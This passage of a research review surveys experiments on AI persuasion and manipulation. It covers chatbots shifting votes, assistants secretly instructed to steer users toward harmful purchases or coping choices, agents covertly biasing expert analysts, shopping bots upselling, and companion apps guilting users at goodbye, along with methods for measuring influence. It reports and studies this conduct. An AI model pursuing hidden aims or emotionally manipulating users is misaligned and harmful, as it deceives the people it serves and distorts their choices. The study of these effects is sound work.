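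The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as a human. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With similar limits, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI had as many turns to answer objections as the unrestricted one, but it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of its replies rather than a better understanding of the other person. However, the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

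People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

A fourth experiment tested whether conversations could influence what people do. The 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some talked with a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, and the rest were in a control group. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, which is the source of the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The ratio is less certain than the difference, because the interval for the canvassers ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also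 had to communicate entirely by text.

### From a paid survey to an election

All of these participants were paid to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a chatbot. The British participants in 2025 could have left after two turns with their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average. This shows that people who sign up for surveys don't find such conversations tedious, but it is little evidence about people who would never sign up.

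Some voters do seek these conversations out. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot for the US midterm elections with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views, so his conversation differed from one with a campaign's advocate, unless such an assistant has an aim its user doesn't know about.

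An assistant with no political aim can still affect votes by making mistakes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests of seven chatbot services by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Claude was wrong on about a third of voting questions and ChatGPT on a tenth. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did some of the testing through its programming interface. The researchers replied that the ordinary website gave similar results.

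Campaigns have also begun to use persuasive chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI systems that text with voters, using material the campaign has approved. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, says it has sent more than 3 million texts this cycle and had over 35,000 conversations. That is about 12 conversations per thousand texts. If each conversation raised support by two percentage points, as Harris's chatbot did, the total would be about 700 votes across several races. But Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle. At the same response rate, one billion texts would start nearly 12 million conversations.

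Vector's figures are self-reported and count conversations, not changes of opinion. The firm says it trained its system in deep canvassing, one of the approaches that did worse than a plain instruction in the British experiments. Deep canvassing may still be a sensible choice, because a voter who can stop replying at any time might tolerate questions better than a stream of facts.

A shift on a 100-point scale need not change a vote either. Lin and colleagues did ask people how they intended to vote, and those intentions moved by roughly as much as the preferences. But Rand himself told AFP that voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes. The donation experiment shows that AI can affect behaviour that costs people money, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing party. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which effects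 on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. The chatbot that shifts stated attitudes most may therefore not win the most votes.

Most of the effect fades. About a third remained after a month in the American experiment, and between 36% and 42% in the British one of 2025. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their later experiments. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on donations after four and a half months.

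This decline is slower than the first month suggests. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 1% would have been left after five months, but 14% was. A small part of the change may therefore last, although the studies used different models and the estimate is imprecise. Fading also matters less for a campaign that contacts people in the week before an election or talks to them repeatedly. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

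Rival campaigns could cancel each other out. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots had effects of similar size, so a voter who talked to both might end up with the same opinion as before. Argyle notes that the average effect of campaigning in the United States is often zero. A campaign could also attack its rival's chatbot as biased, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that this would make the chatbot less persuasive.

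However, the effects cancel only if both sides reach the same people with equally good systems. A party that adopts the technology one election earlier, or can afford many more conversations, would keep an advantage. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models could favour one side by choosing which positions the models will argue for. Local races and ballot measures may have no organised opponent to reply, and the Massachusetts result suggests that voters are also easier to persuade in these contests.

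## Assistants with a hidden aim

People can usually tell which way a campaign's chatbot is pushing them, but when they ask an assistant for help, they tend to assume its advice serves them. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that people know a billboard or a used-car salesman is trying to sell them something, and can walk away. The experiments in this section mostly remove that knowledge by giving an assistant a hidden aim, a goal its users aren't told about. Researchers then measure what the users decide.

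### Bad purchases and bad coping

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. About half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario came with four options, one that suited the user it described and three that were harmful. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist, sold only by pre-order and with few or no reviews, or one with a low initial price and a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Harmful ways of coping included self-blame and venting without trying to solve the problem.

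Participants rated the four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral assistant was told to serve the user. The manipulative assistant was told to promote one harmful option, and its prompt offered it 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same instructions as the manipulative one, plus a list of psychological tactics. All three received the participant's personality scores.

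| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different purchase rates, 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one. Those figures would reduce the gap from 33 percentage points to about 27, which is still large.

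The gap between the two groups reflects both the manipulative assistant's push towards bad choices and the loss of the neutral assistant's good advice, which moved many people to the best option. The experiment can't separate these effects because no group reconsidered its choices without an assistant. The first set of ratings is only a partial substitute for such a group. More than a quarter of the purchase decisions made with the neutral assistant also ended in a switch to a harmful option, which suggests that people were often unsure to begin with.

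The list of tactics made no detectable difference to what people chose. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, but the data don't rule out a moderate benefit from the tactics. The percentages imply about 40 people in each of the six groups, with three decisions per person. Even if those decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative assistants would be about 13 percentage points. The list's effect on ratings may also depend on the subject. Shifts relative to the neutral assistant were larger with the list for purchases and smaller with it for emotional problems.

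Both manipulative assistants were instructed to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and GPT-4o presumably knew plenty of tactics already. The experiment therefore shows only that a written list adds little to the tactics the model can devise itself. When GPT-4o had the list, it mostly chose pleasant methods. In emotional conversations, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the person feel good, while 5.1% used guilt.

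Most people thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% said so of the plain manipulative assistant and 78.9% of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. The researchers did not ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some people raised it themselves. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% did so about the plain manipulative assistant, 28.9% about the one with tactics, and nobody about the neutral one. At least for purchases, the list of tactics may have made the assistant easier to suspect without making it more effective.

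These decisions had no consequences, because the participants were choosing unbranded, hypothetical products for an imaginary user. People spending their own money would have more reason to check whether a product exists. Among the traits the researchers tested as possible sources of vulnerability, lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in purchases (p = 0.03). But they tested many traits, and most of the other associations they discuss did not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

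### A covert goal with and without tactics

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale and asked people to commit to something after the conversation. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Two versions of Gemini 3 Pro had the covert goal of winning people over to one side of a question, but only one had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards instead of talking to the model.

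The cards were slanted too, so the experiment measures only the influence a conversation adds beyond that of one-sided reading. Participants could not leave the browser window to check what the model told them.

In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers recorded whether people strengthened an existing belief or crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. The second measure is crude because a move from 49 to 51 counts as much as one from 10 to 90.

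Participants then faced two more decisions, one of which involved money. For instance, they could give up part of a $3 bonus to support a fictitious campaign group that they believed was real.

| Subject | Beliefs | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards | Both raised petition signing | No detectable difference in donations |
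| Finance | Both changed more beliefs than the cards | No detectable difference in requests for a financial adviser | Both raised investment of a bonus |
| Health | Only the version with tactics made more people change sides | No detectable difference in requests for a health adviser | No detectable difference in paying for a trial |

Beliefs changed in all three subjects, but a conversation raised only two of the six kinds of commitment. Those two increases suggest that people held their new opinions firmly enough to sign a petition, but they aren't evidence of a separate influence on behaviour. Participants could sign only a petition that agreed with their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures that supported the model's side, so anyone the model persuaded became a possible signatory.

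The investment result is similarly ambiguous. People decided how much of a small bonus to stake on the plan they had just made. Talking the plan through may have made them more confident in it, whichever fund the model recommended. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation helped people engage with the technical details.

In health, the version of the model without tactics did worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from focus groups. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which may be a side effect of its safety training. King (2026) notes in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that success in one subject did not predict success in another. King also cautions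 that the results may not predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

Results also differed by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries showing a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely than the others to make commitments about policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A change in stated belief is therefore a poor predictor of what people will do, at least when comparing countries.

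#### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

The researchers measured propensity (how often the model used manipulative tactics) separately from efficacy (how much people changed). Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. If each reply were independent of the others, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one tactic 84% of the time with the instructions and 37% of the time without them.

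On policy, however, the two versions changed beliefs and raised petition signing to a similar degree. A likely reason is that most replies contained none of the tactics, even when the model had instructions to use them. The efficacy measure counts any change of mind, including those produced by good arguments. If arguments caused most of the change in both versions, a few more appeals to fear would hardly affect the total. The British political experiments are consistent with this explanation, since telling a chatbot to supply facts made it more persuasive than telling it to use most psychological techniques.

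People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, though these were among the tactics it used most. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it disparaged an outside group or encouraged them to doubt their surroundings.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear because a person was already resisting, in which case the tactic did not cause the failure. An experimenter would have to assign each tactic at random to find out.

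The version instructed to use manipulative tactics strengthened more beliefs about investment than the other version did, and it was the only one that made more people change sides about supplements. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the model actually manipulated people more in finance and health.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Participants in these experiments knew little about the products or funds they were choosing between. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested professionals doing their own kind of work. They asked 50 analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to analyse a data set with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was in its fellowship programme.

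The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. The board would consider a productivity gain of about 3 to 4% sufficient. The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, which statistical comparison to use, which farms to cover and how to weight the data, and each choice had two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of money spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

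A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side. According to a Ukrainian news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, it also had to drop that side if the evidence favoured the other option.

The main result of Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The rate was 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for the choice of farms. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the expected rate without any influence is 50%, whatever the analysts would have preferred. The paper also reports the result as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference if 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14%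 do when the agent opposes it.

Analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for one switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The paper's own estimate of the difference is 53 points. An existing opinion therefore gave some protection, since a disagreeing agent prevailed in 60% of these cases rather than 86%. But analysts happened to have a view on these decisions, so they may have cared more about them.

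#### From the method to the recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the final recommendations, but its influence there looked weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The main analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the test was one-sided and that the result was significant only without adjustment for participants' characteristics (p = 0.037). With about 25 analysts in each group, the study could easily have missed a substantial effect.

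The recommendation could still depend on the agent despite the small direct effect. By that stage the analysts were comparing an estimate of the productivity gain with a threshold, and the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. An agent can therefore influence a decision by influencing the calculation behind it, without arguing for the decision itself. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

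If many teams use the same agent, their conclusions may agree because of its influence, and a reader might take that agreement as confirmation. Suppose analysts would otherwise split evenly on each choice, but two who work separately with agents that favour the same option each choose it 86% of the time. Both choose it 0.86² = 74% of the time and both reject it 0.14² = 2% of the time, so they agree in 76% of cases instead of 50%. Over four independent choices, a third of such pairs would agree on everything, compared with one in 16 by chance.

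#### Deference or a good argument?

Of the analysts who answered the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who said it had taken the lead. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

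That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question asked for reasons, and an analyst who accepts an argument would naturally give the argument and not its source. As TecnoAndroid observes, people can follow a sound argument without giving up their judgement. The experiment can't show whether analysts found the case convincing or went along because the agent was writing the code anyway. It also had no group working with an agent that presented both sides, and none working with a human colleague who argued for one side, although a capable junior analyst might have been just as influential.

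UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two limits of the study, which covered a single task and used agents that the researchers had deliberately configured to favour an option. An ordinary agent may favour one less strongly, or not at all.

The analysts may have done better work with the agent, even though they followed it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes another 11 analysts who worked without an agent. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. But these 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused the difference.

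Both options in the farm task were reasonable, so the analysts lost little by deferring. But people also defer when doing so leads them to wrong answers. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. In these experiments, an AI gave deliberately false suggestions on difficult questions. Participants could always say that they did not know, but they did so far less often when they saw a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

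*The Illusion of Choice* tested a system that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the system to slant its presentation of the evidence. People's decisions became up to 50 percentage points less accurate. Delegating the decisions to AI agents reduced the loss, but the agents' accuracy still fell by up to 28 points.

### Shopping, writing and saying goodbye

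The beneficiaries are more obvious when an assistant steers people for commercial gain. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change, so a higher price cost them real money. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. One of that version's messages about a black T-shirt included the question, "wouldn’t you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?"

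The steering chatbot raised average spending by more than one euro, and the products had no better customer ratings. But people who used the ordinary chatbots also spent more than those who searched. Zac and Gal attribute part of this to the chatbots' habit of recommending well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. The hidden aim explains only part of the extra euro, so an auditor could find that a shopping assistant raises spending even though nobody instructed it to. The experiment didn't test paid placement, in which an advertiser pays for a particular product to appear.

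A writing assistant can influence people without giving any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was configured to favour one side. The favoured view appeared in what these people wrote and, to some extent, in their answers to a later survey. The survey is better evidence that their views changed, because someone may accept a suggested sentence to save effort without believing it.

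Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two larger experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on several social and political issues. Biased suggestions that appeared as people wrote shifted their attitudes more than similar arguments shown as fixed text. The extra effect may come from timing, or from people treating the words they accepted as their own. This is some of the better evidence that interaction itself adds to persuasion, although the assistant completed sentences and did not answer objections.

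Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

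The multiple is large partly because the baseline is small, since most people who say goodbye then stop. The researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The more manipulative replies also made them more inclined to abandon the app. A company that measured only session length would count the tactic as a success and might not notice the lost users until much later.

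The farewells are the only case here in which researchers observed products already in use. But observing a tactic doesn't show where it came from. A developer could have written it into the companion's instructions, the model could have copied it from romantic fiction, or training on engagement could have favored it.

### An aim supplied in a sentence

In the experiments on advice, the researchers chose the assistants' aim. They did not test whether a model would adopt one by itself, as the simulated chatbots trained on user feedback did. The assistants also did not learn from the outcome. The points that Sabour and colleagues offered GPT-4o were only words in its prompt, so a participant choosing the best product did not change how the assistant behaved with the next participant.

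The results still partly count as strategic influence, because the assistants could plan within a conversation. The analyst study came close to testing this, since a coin flip changed the agent's goal and the analysts' choices changed accordingly. GPT-4o's tactics also varied with the subject. It used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems, and it used guilt about twice as often in emotional conversations.

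That is adapting to a topic, which is easier than adapting to a person. Sabour and colleagues gave all their assistants the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations to cards, but the cards differed in wording and length as well as being unable to respond. It is still unknown how much these assistants gained from reacting to the individual.

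The bandit adversary required fitting a model of the learner and training against it. Sabour and colleagues only gave written instructions to a general-purpose model, which they used on six different problems. A shop or political group could do the same without data on its targets or expertise in machine learning.

The lack of feedback probably limits how persuasive an assistant with a hidden aim can become, although the reward model in the British political experiments made commercial models only slightly more persuasive. Purchases would provide a clearer signal than opinion scores, and shops already record them.

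### Whether people notice and whether warnings help

People judge influence largely by how it feels. In an essay in The Transmitter, a scientist describes a colleague who was sure that an AI's comments had not swayed them. The scientist was sceptical but admitted to using much the same test: "Does it feel like AI is influencing me?"

The experiments give that test little support. Most of Sabour and colleagues' participants found the manipulative assistant helpful. Zac and Gal's shoppers did not detect the steering, although those who used a chatbot reported less trust and more difficulty than those who searched. This implies that general distrust of AI doesn't stop people from following it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analyst study, likewise says that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect. But the study had only 50 analysts, so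 it could have detected only large differences between groups.

Warnings have been tested much less. Sabour, Akbulut, Herdagdelen and their colleagues all kept the aim hidden until the task was over, so their results can't show what effect disclosure would have had. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling people about the writing assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not significantly reduce the shift in their attitudes.

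Warnings worked better in Epstein and Robertson's search experiments, possibly because a searcher who knows about the bias can scroll down and read the other side, while a writer who knows the suggestions are biased still has to think of the missing arguments unaided.

If so, a better remedy would be to supply those arguments. According to 凤凰网, the analyst study proposes that agents present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The study didn't test either idea, but its results suggest that asking first would have limited benefit, since analysts who already had a view still abandoned it in most cases where the agent disagreed.

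Both remedies also depend on the cooperation of whoever configures the assistant, and an operator with something to hide has no reason to cooperate. Outside checks don't need the operator's cooperation. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in the shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. Such a check might catch a hard sell for a T-shirt, but it would be much less likely to catch the analysts' agents, which made honest arguments for reasonable options. Their bias becomes visible only when many conversations are compared.

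## How to measure strategic influence

Comparing many conversations can expose an assistant's bias, but the size of the bias depends on what researchers compare them with. The effect of an algorithm is the difference between what people do under it and what the same people would do under a stated alternative:

effect = E[Y(algorithm)] − E[Y(alternative)]

Here Y is an outcome, such as a purchase or a vote, and E is the average over people. Nobody can observe one person under both conditions at once, so experimenters assign people to conditions at random and compare the averages.

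### Choosing the alternative

Suppose customers of an online shop spend an average of €30 a month when its recommender suggests products. The table gives invented figures for three alternatives.

| Alternative | Spending under it | Effect of the recommender | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | €20 | +€10 | Having recommendations at all |
| Random products | €26 | +€4 | Choosing which products to recommend |
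| Products that serve the customer's own goals | €24 | +€6 | Pursuing the shop's goals and not the customer's |

None of these is the only correct figure, so a shop that wants to look harmless can accurately quote €4 and a critic can accurately quote €10.

A "no algorithm" baseline can also be hard to define. A feed has to put posts in some order, and date order favours accounts that post often. Random actions aren't neutral either, since a notification sent at a random hour may wake someone up. The comparison with the customer's own goals comes closest to the worry that an algorithm works against its users, but it requires finding out what those goals are and building a system that serves them.

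Sabour and colleagues made roughly that comparison when they tested a manipulative shopping assistant against a neutral one. People switched to harmful products 33 percentage points more often with the manipulative assistant. If people reconsidering alone had switched to such products 40% of the time (an invented figure), the manipulative assistant's effect relative to no assistant would have been only 21 points.

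### A four-group experiment

An experiment with four groups can separate the effect of selecting actions for their influence from the effect of adapting them to the individual. It borrows a control from conditioning research, in which one animal's behaviour determines when it receives food or a shock, and a second, "yoked" animal receives the same events at the same times regardless of its own behaviour. Here are possible groups for the bandit task, with invented results.

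| Group | How the rewards are placed | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random, within the budget | 50% |
| Fixed | In the best single sequence the researchers can find | 65% |
| Yoked | In the sequence the adaptive algorithm produced for someone else | 60% |
| Adaptive | In response to the person's own choices | 70% |

The fixed group's 15-point lead over the random group measures the effect of selecting a sequence without adapting it. This is already strategic influence if training or planning selected the sequence for that effect.

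The adaptive and yoked groups receive the same sequences, so the adaptive group's 10-point lead measures the effect of responding to the individual, as in the test suggested earlier for RaCaS.

In practice, adaptation gains the algorithm's owner 5 points rather than 10, because the owner could have used the best fixed sequence instead. The yoked group does worse than the fixed group in this example because its sequences suited somebody else, while the fixed sequence suited people in general. If the yoked group had matched the adaptive group, the algorithm's success would have come from good sequences, not from its reactions.

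The comparison with the fixed group depends on how well researchers search for a good fixed sequence. If they put far more effort into training the adaptive algorithm than into this search, they will overestimate the value of adaptation. They also need to choose the fixed sequence using other participants, because the sequence that performs best in one group usually does so partly by chance.

Researchers could also choose the target square by coin flip for each participant, which would cancel out any general preference for left or right. A fifth group could face an adaptive algorithm that optimizes only for the next response, to show how much of the influence comes from planning further ahead. That comparison would work better with a feed than with the bandit task, where a reward can't affect the choice it is attached to, so an algorithm that considers only the next response would have nothing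 to optimize.

Yoking works less well for chatbots. A reply written for someone else may ignore what the person has just said and may fail to persuade simply because it makes no sense. The experiment would then exaggerate the value of adaptation. Researchers could reduce this problem by pairing people who open with similar objections.

The algorithm should also stop learning before the test begins. If it keeps learning, the last participant faces a different algorithm from the first, and each person's choices affect how it treats the next. To study continued learning, researchers would have to run several separate copies, each with its own participants. The number of copies would then matter as well as the number of people, because a single copy might have found an unusually good tactic by chance.

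### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the difference the experiment should detect and σ is the standard deviation between people. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

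Suppose an algorithm raises a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 51%. Each person either votes for the candidate or doesn't, which gives a standard deviation of 50 percentage points when the vote is evenly split. The experiment then needs 15.7 × 50², or about 39,200 people per group.

Suppose an adversary raises the target share in a bandit task by 20 points, and individuals vary by 15 points (an illustrative figure). The formula gives 15.7 × (15/20)², or about 9 people per group. A standard correction for such small groups would add one or two.

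The election experiment is about 4,400 times larger. A factor of 400 comes from its effect being a twentieth of the size. The remaining factor of 11 comes from measuring one choice per voter, rather than the 100 choices each participant makes in the bandit task. This is one reason laboratory tasks have produced such clear results and are little help in predicting effects on elections.

Comparisons that isolate adaptation need more people than a measurement of the total effect. Detecting a 5-point gap between the adaptive and yoked groups takes about 140 people in each, or roughly 570 across the four groups. A strict correction for three comparisons raises the requirement to about 190 per group. The bandit adversary's live test had 157 people in total, ample for detecting a 20-point effect but too few to divide into four groups.

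An election experiment needs fewer participants if researchers ask people beforehand whom they support. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the required sample by 81%, to about 7,500 people per group. This works for stated preferences but not for votes in a secret ballot, where researchers can sometimes check who voted, but not for whom.

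### From influence to manipulation

To show manipulation, researchers need evidence about how the influence worked and whom it hurt. A large effect alone doesn't provide this, even in a well-designed experiment.

To find out whether people lost by their own standards, researchers can ask them to state their goals before they interact with the algorithm. A shopper might set a budget and list the features that matter. The loss is how much further they fall short of those goals than the control group does. Neither people's earlier preferences nor their later ones are a safe standard alone, as with a recommender's objective, so researchers could also ask people to judge the outcome afterwards and report where those judgements differ from the original goals.

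Usage is a poor substitute for either. Gausen describes a month-long randomised trial in which 3,500 people talked with AI systems that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Over the month, people increasingly sought out the AI but enjoyed talking to it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

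Awareness of steering is hard to measure because some people will report steering that didn't happen. Suppose 30% of those who used a steering assistant say it pushed them towards something, but so do 20% of those who used a neutral one. If people who noticed nothing make false reports at the same 20% rate in both groups, only 12.5% of the first group noticed the steering. A stricter test is to ask which of two options the assistant favoured, since people who noticed nothing should be right about half the time. This question has to come after the main decision, or it will make people suspect steering before they decide.

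To test whether the influence lasts, researchers need to measure both the treated group and the control group a second time. In the bandit task, they could add another 50 choices with rewards assigned at random and record how quickly the preference for the target fades. In longer studies, people drop out, and if those who felt manipulated are less likely to return, the follow-up will make the algorithm look more benign than it was.

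The average can also hide serious harm to a few people, as it can in studies of feeds. An average effect of one percentage point could mean that 5% of people became 20 points more likely to choose the harmful option and nobody else changed. If researchers know in advance who the 5% are, they need about 90 of them per group to detect a rise from 50% to 70%. Finding those 90 by screening the general public would mean screening about 1,800 people per group, which is still far fewer than the 39,200 per group needed to detect the average effect.

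Researchers usually don't know in advance which traits make people susceptible to influence. If they test twenty traits at the 5% level and none is actually linked to susceptibility, they will still get one false positive on average, so a trait found this way needs confirmation with new participants. They also can't directly identify which individuals were harmed, because they never see what each person would have done without the influence.

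### Performative power

Regulators who suspect a platform of steering people may have no access to its algorithm and no idea what it was trained to do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that requires neither. Performative power is the most that a firm could change people's behaviour through the actions open to it:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

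U is the set of people, and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as different rankings. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the gap between the two, for example in minutes of video watched. The formula averages this gap over everyone, then takes the largest average (sup) that any action could produce. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic service, whose power is its ability to alter traffic by changing its published forecasts.

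Gaps can't be negative, so opposite changes don't cancel out. If a new ranking led half of a platform's users to watch ten more minutes of political video and the other half ten fewer, comparing average viewing time under the old and new rankings would show no effect, but the platform's power would be at least ten minutes.

A firm's power also limits how much it can gain by steering people. A firm can improve its predictions by learning what people are like or by making them more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that making people more predictable can reduce the firm's prediction error by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's power and L is the maximum change in error per unit change in behaviour. A firm with very little power therefore has little reason to steer. In a simplified market model, a monopolist has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, while competition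 between two firms offering the same service can reduce their power to zero. This fits the evidence from repeated games that people are harder to exploit when they can leave.

In practice, investigators can test only a few of a firm's possible actions, so any effect they find is a lower bound on P. A large effect shows that the firm has power, but the firm could still have power if the measured effect is small, so a regulator could rarely use the 4LP limit to clear a firm of suspicion.

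Hardt and colleagues obtained one lower bound from an existing study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per showing by 0.0048, or 21% of the second slot's usual rate.

#### A field test on Google

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the idea on people's everyday searches. Their case was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results and displayed its own in a prominent box.

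The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before they appeared. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid shopping boxes and adverts, sometimes along with a swap. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Over five months, 85 volunteers supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

The top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it appeared second, a loss of 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when it appeared third. On pages with a shopping box, a one-place drop and the presence of boxes and adverts together reduced its clicks by 66%. Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks, but Google's own first choice received more in that position than other results did, so people were also responding to relevance.

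This is strong evidence that Google could redirect traffic, and it comes from ordinary searches rather than a mock search engine. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not represent the public. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Commission found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain.

The researchers kept the changes small. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because the altered results were so much worse, and people who become annoyed with a search engine may search differently afterwards. Larger changes might have revealed more power.

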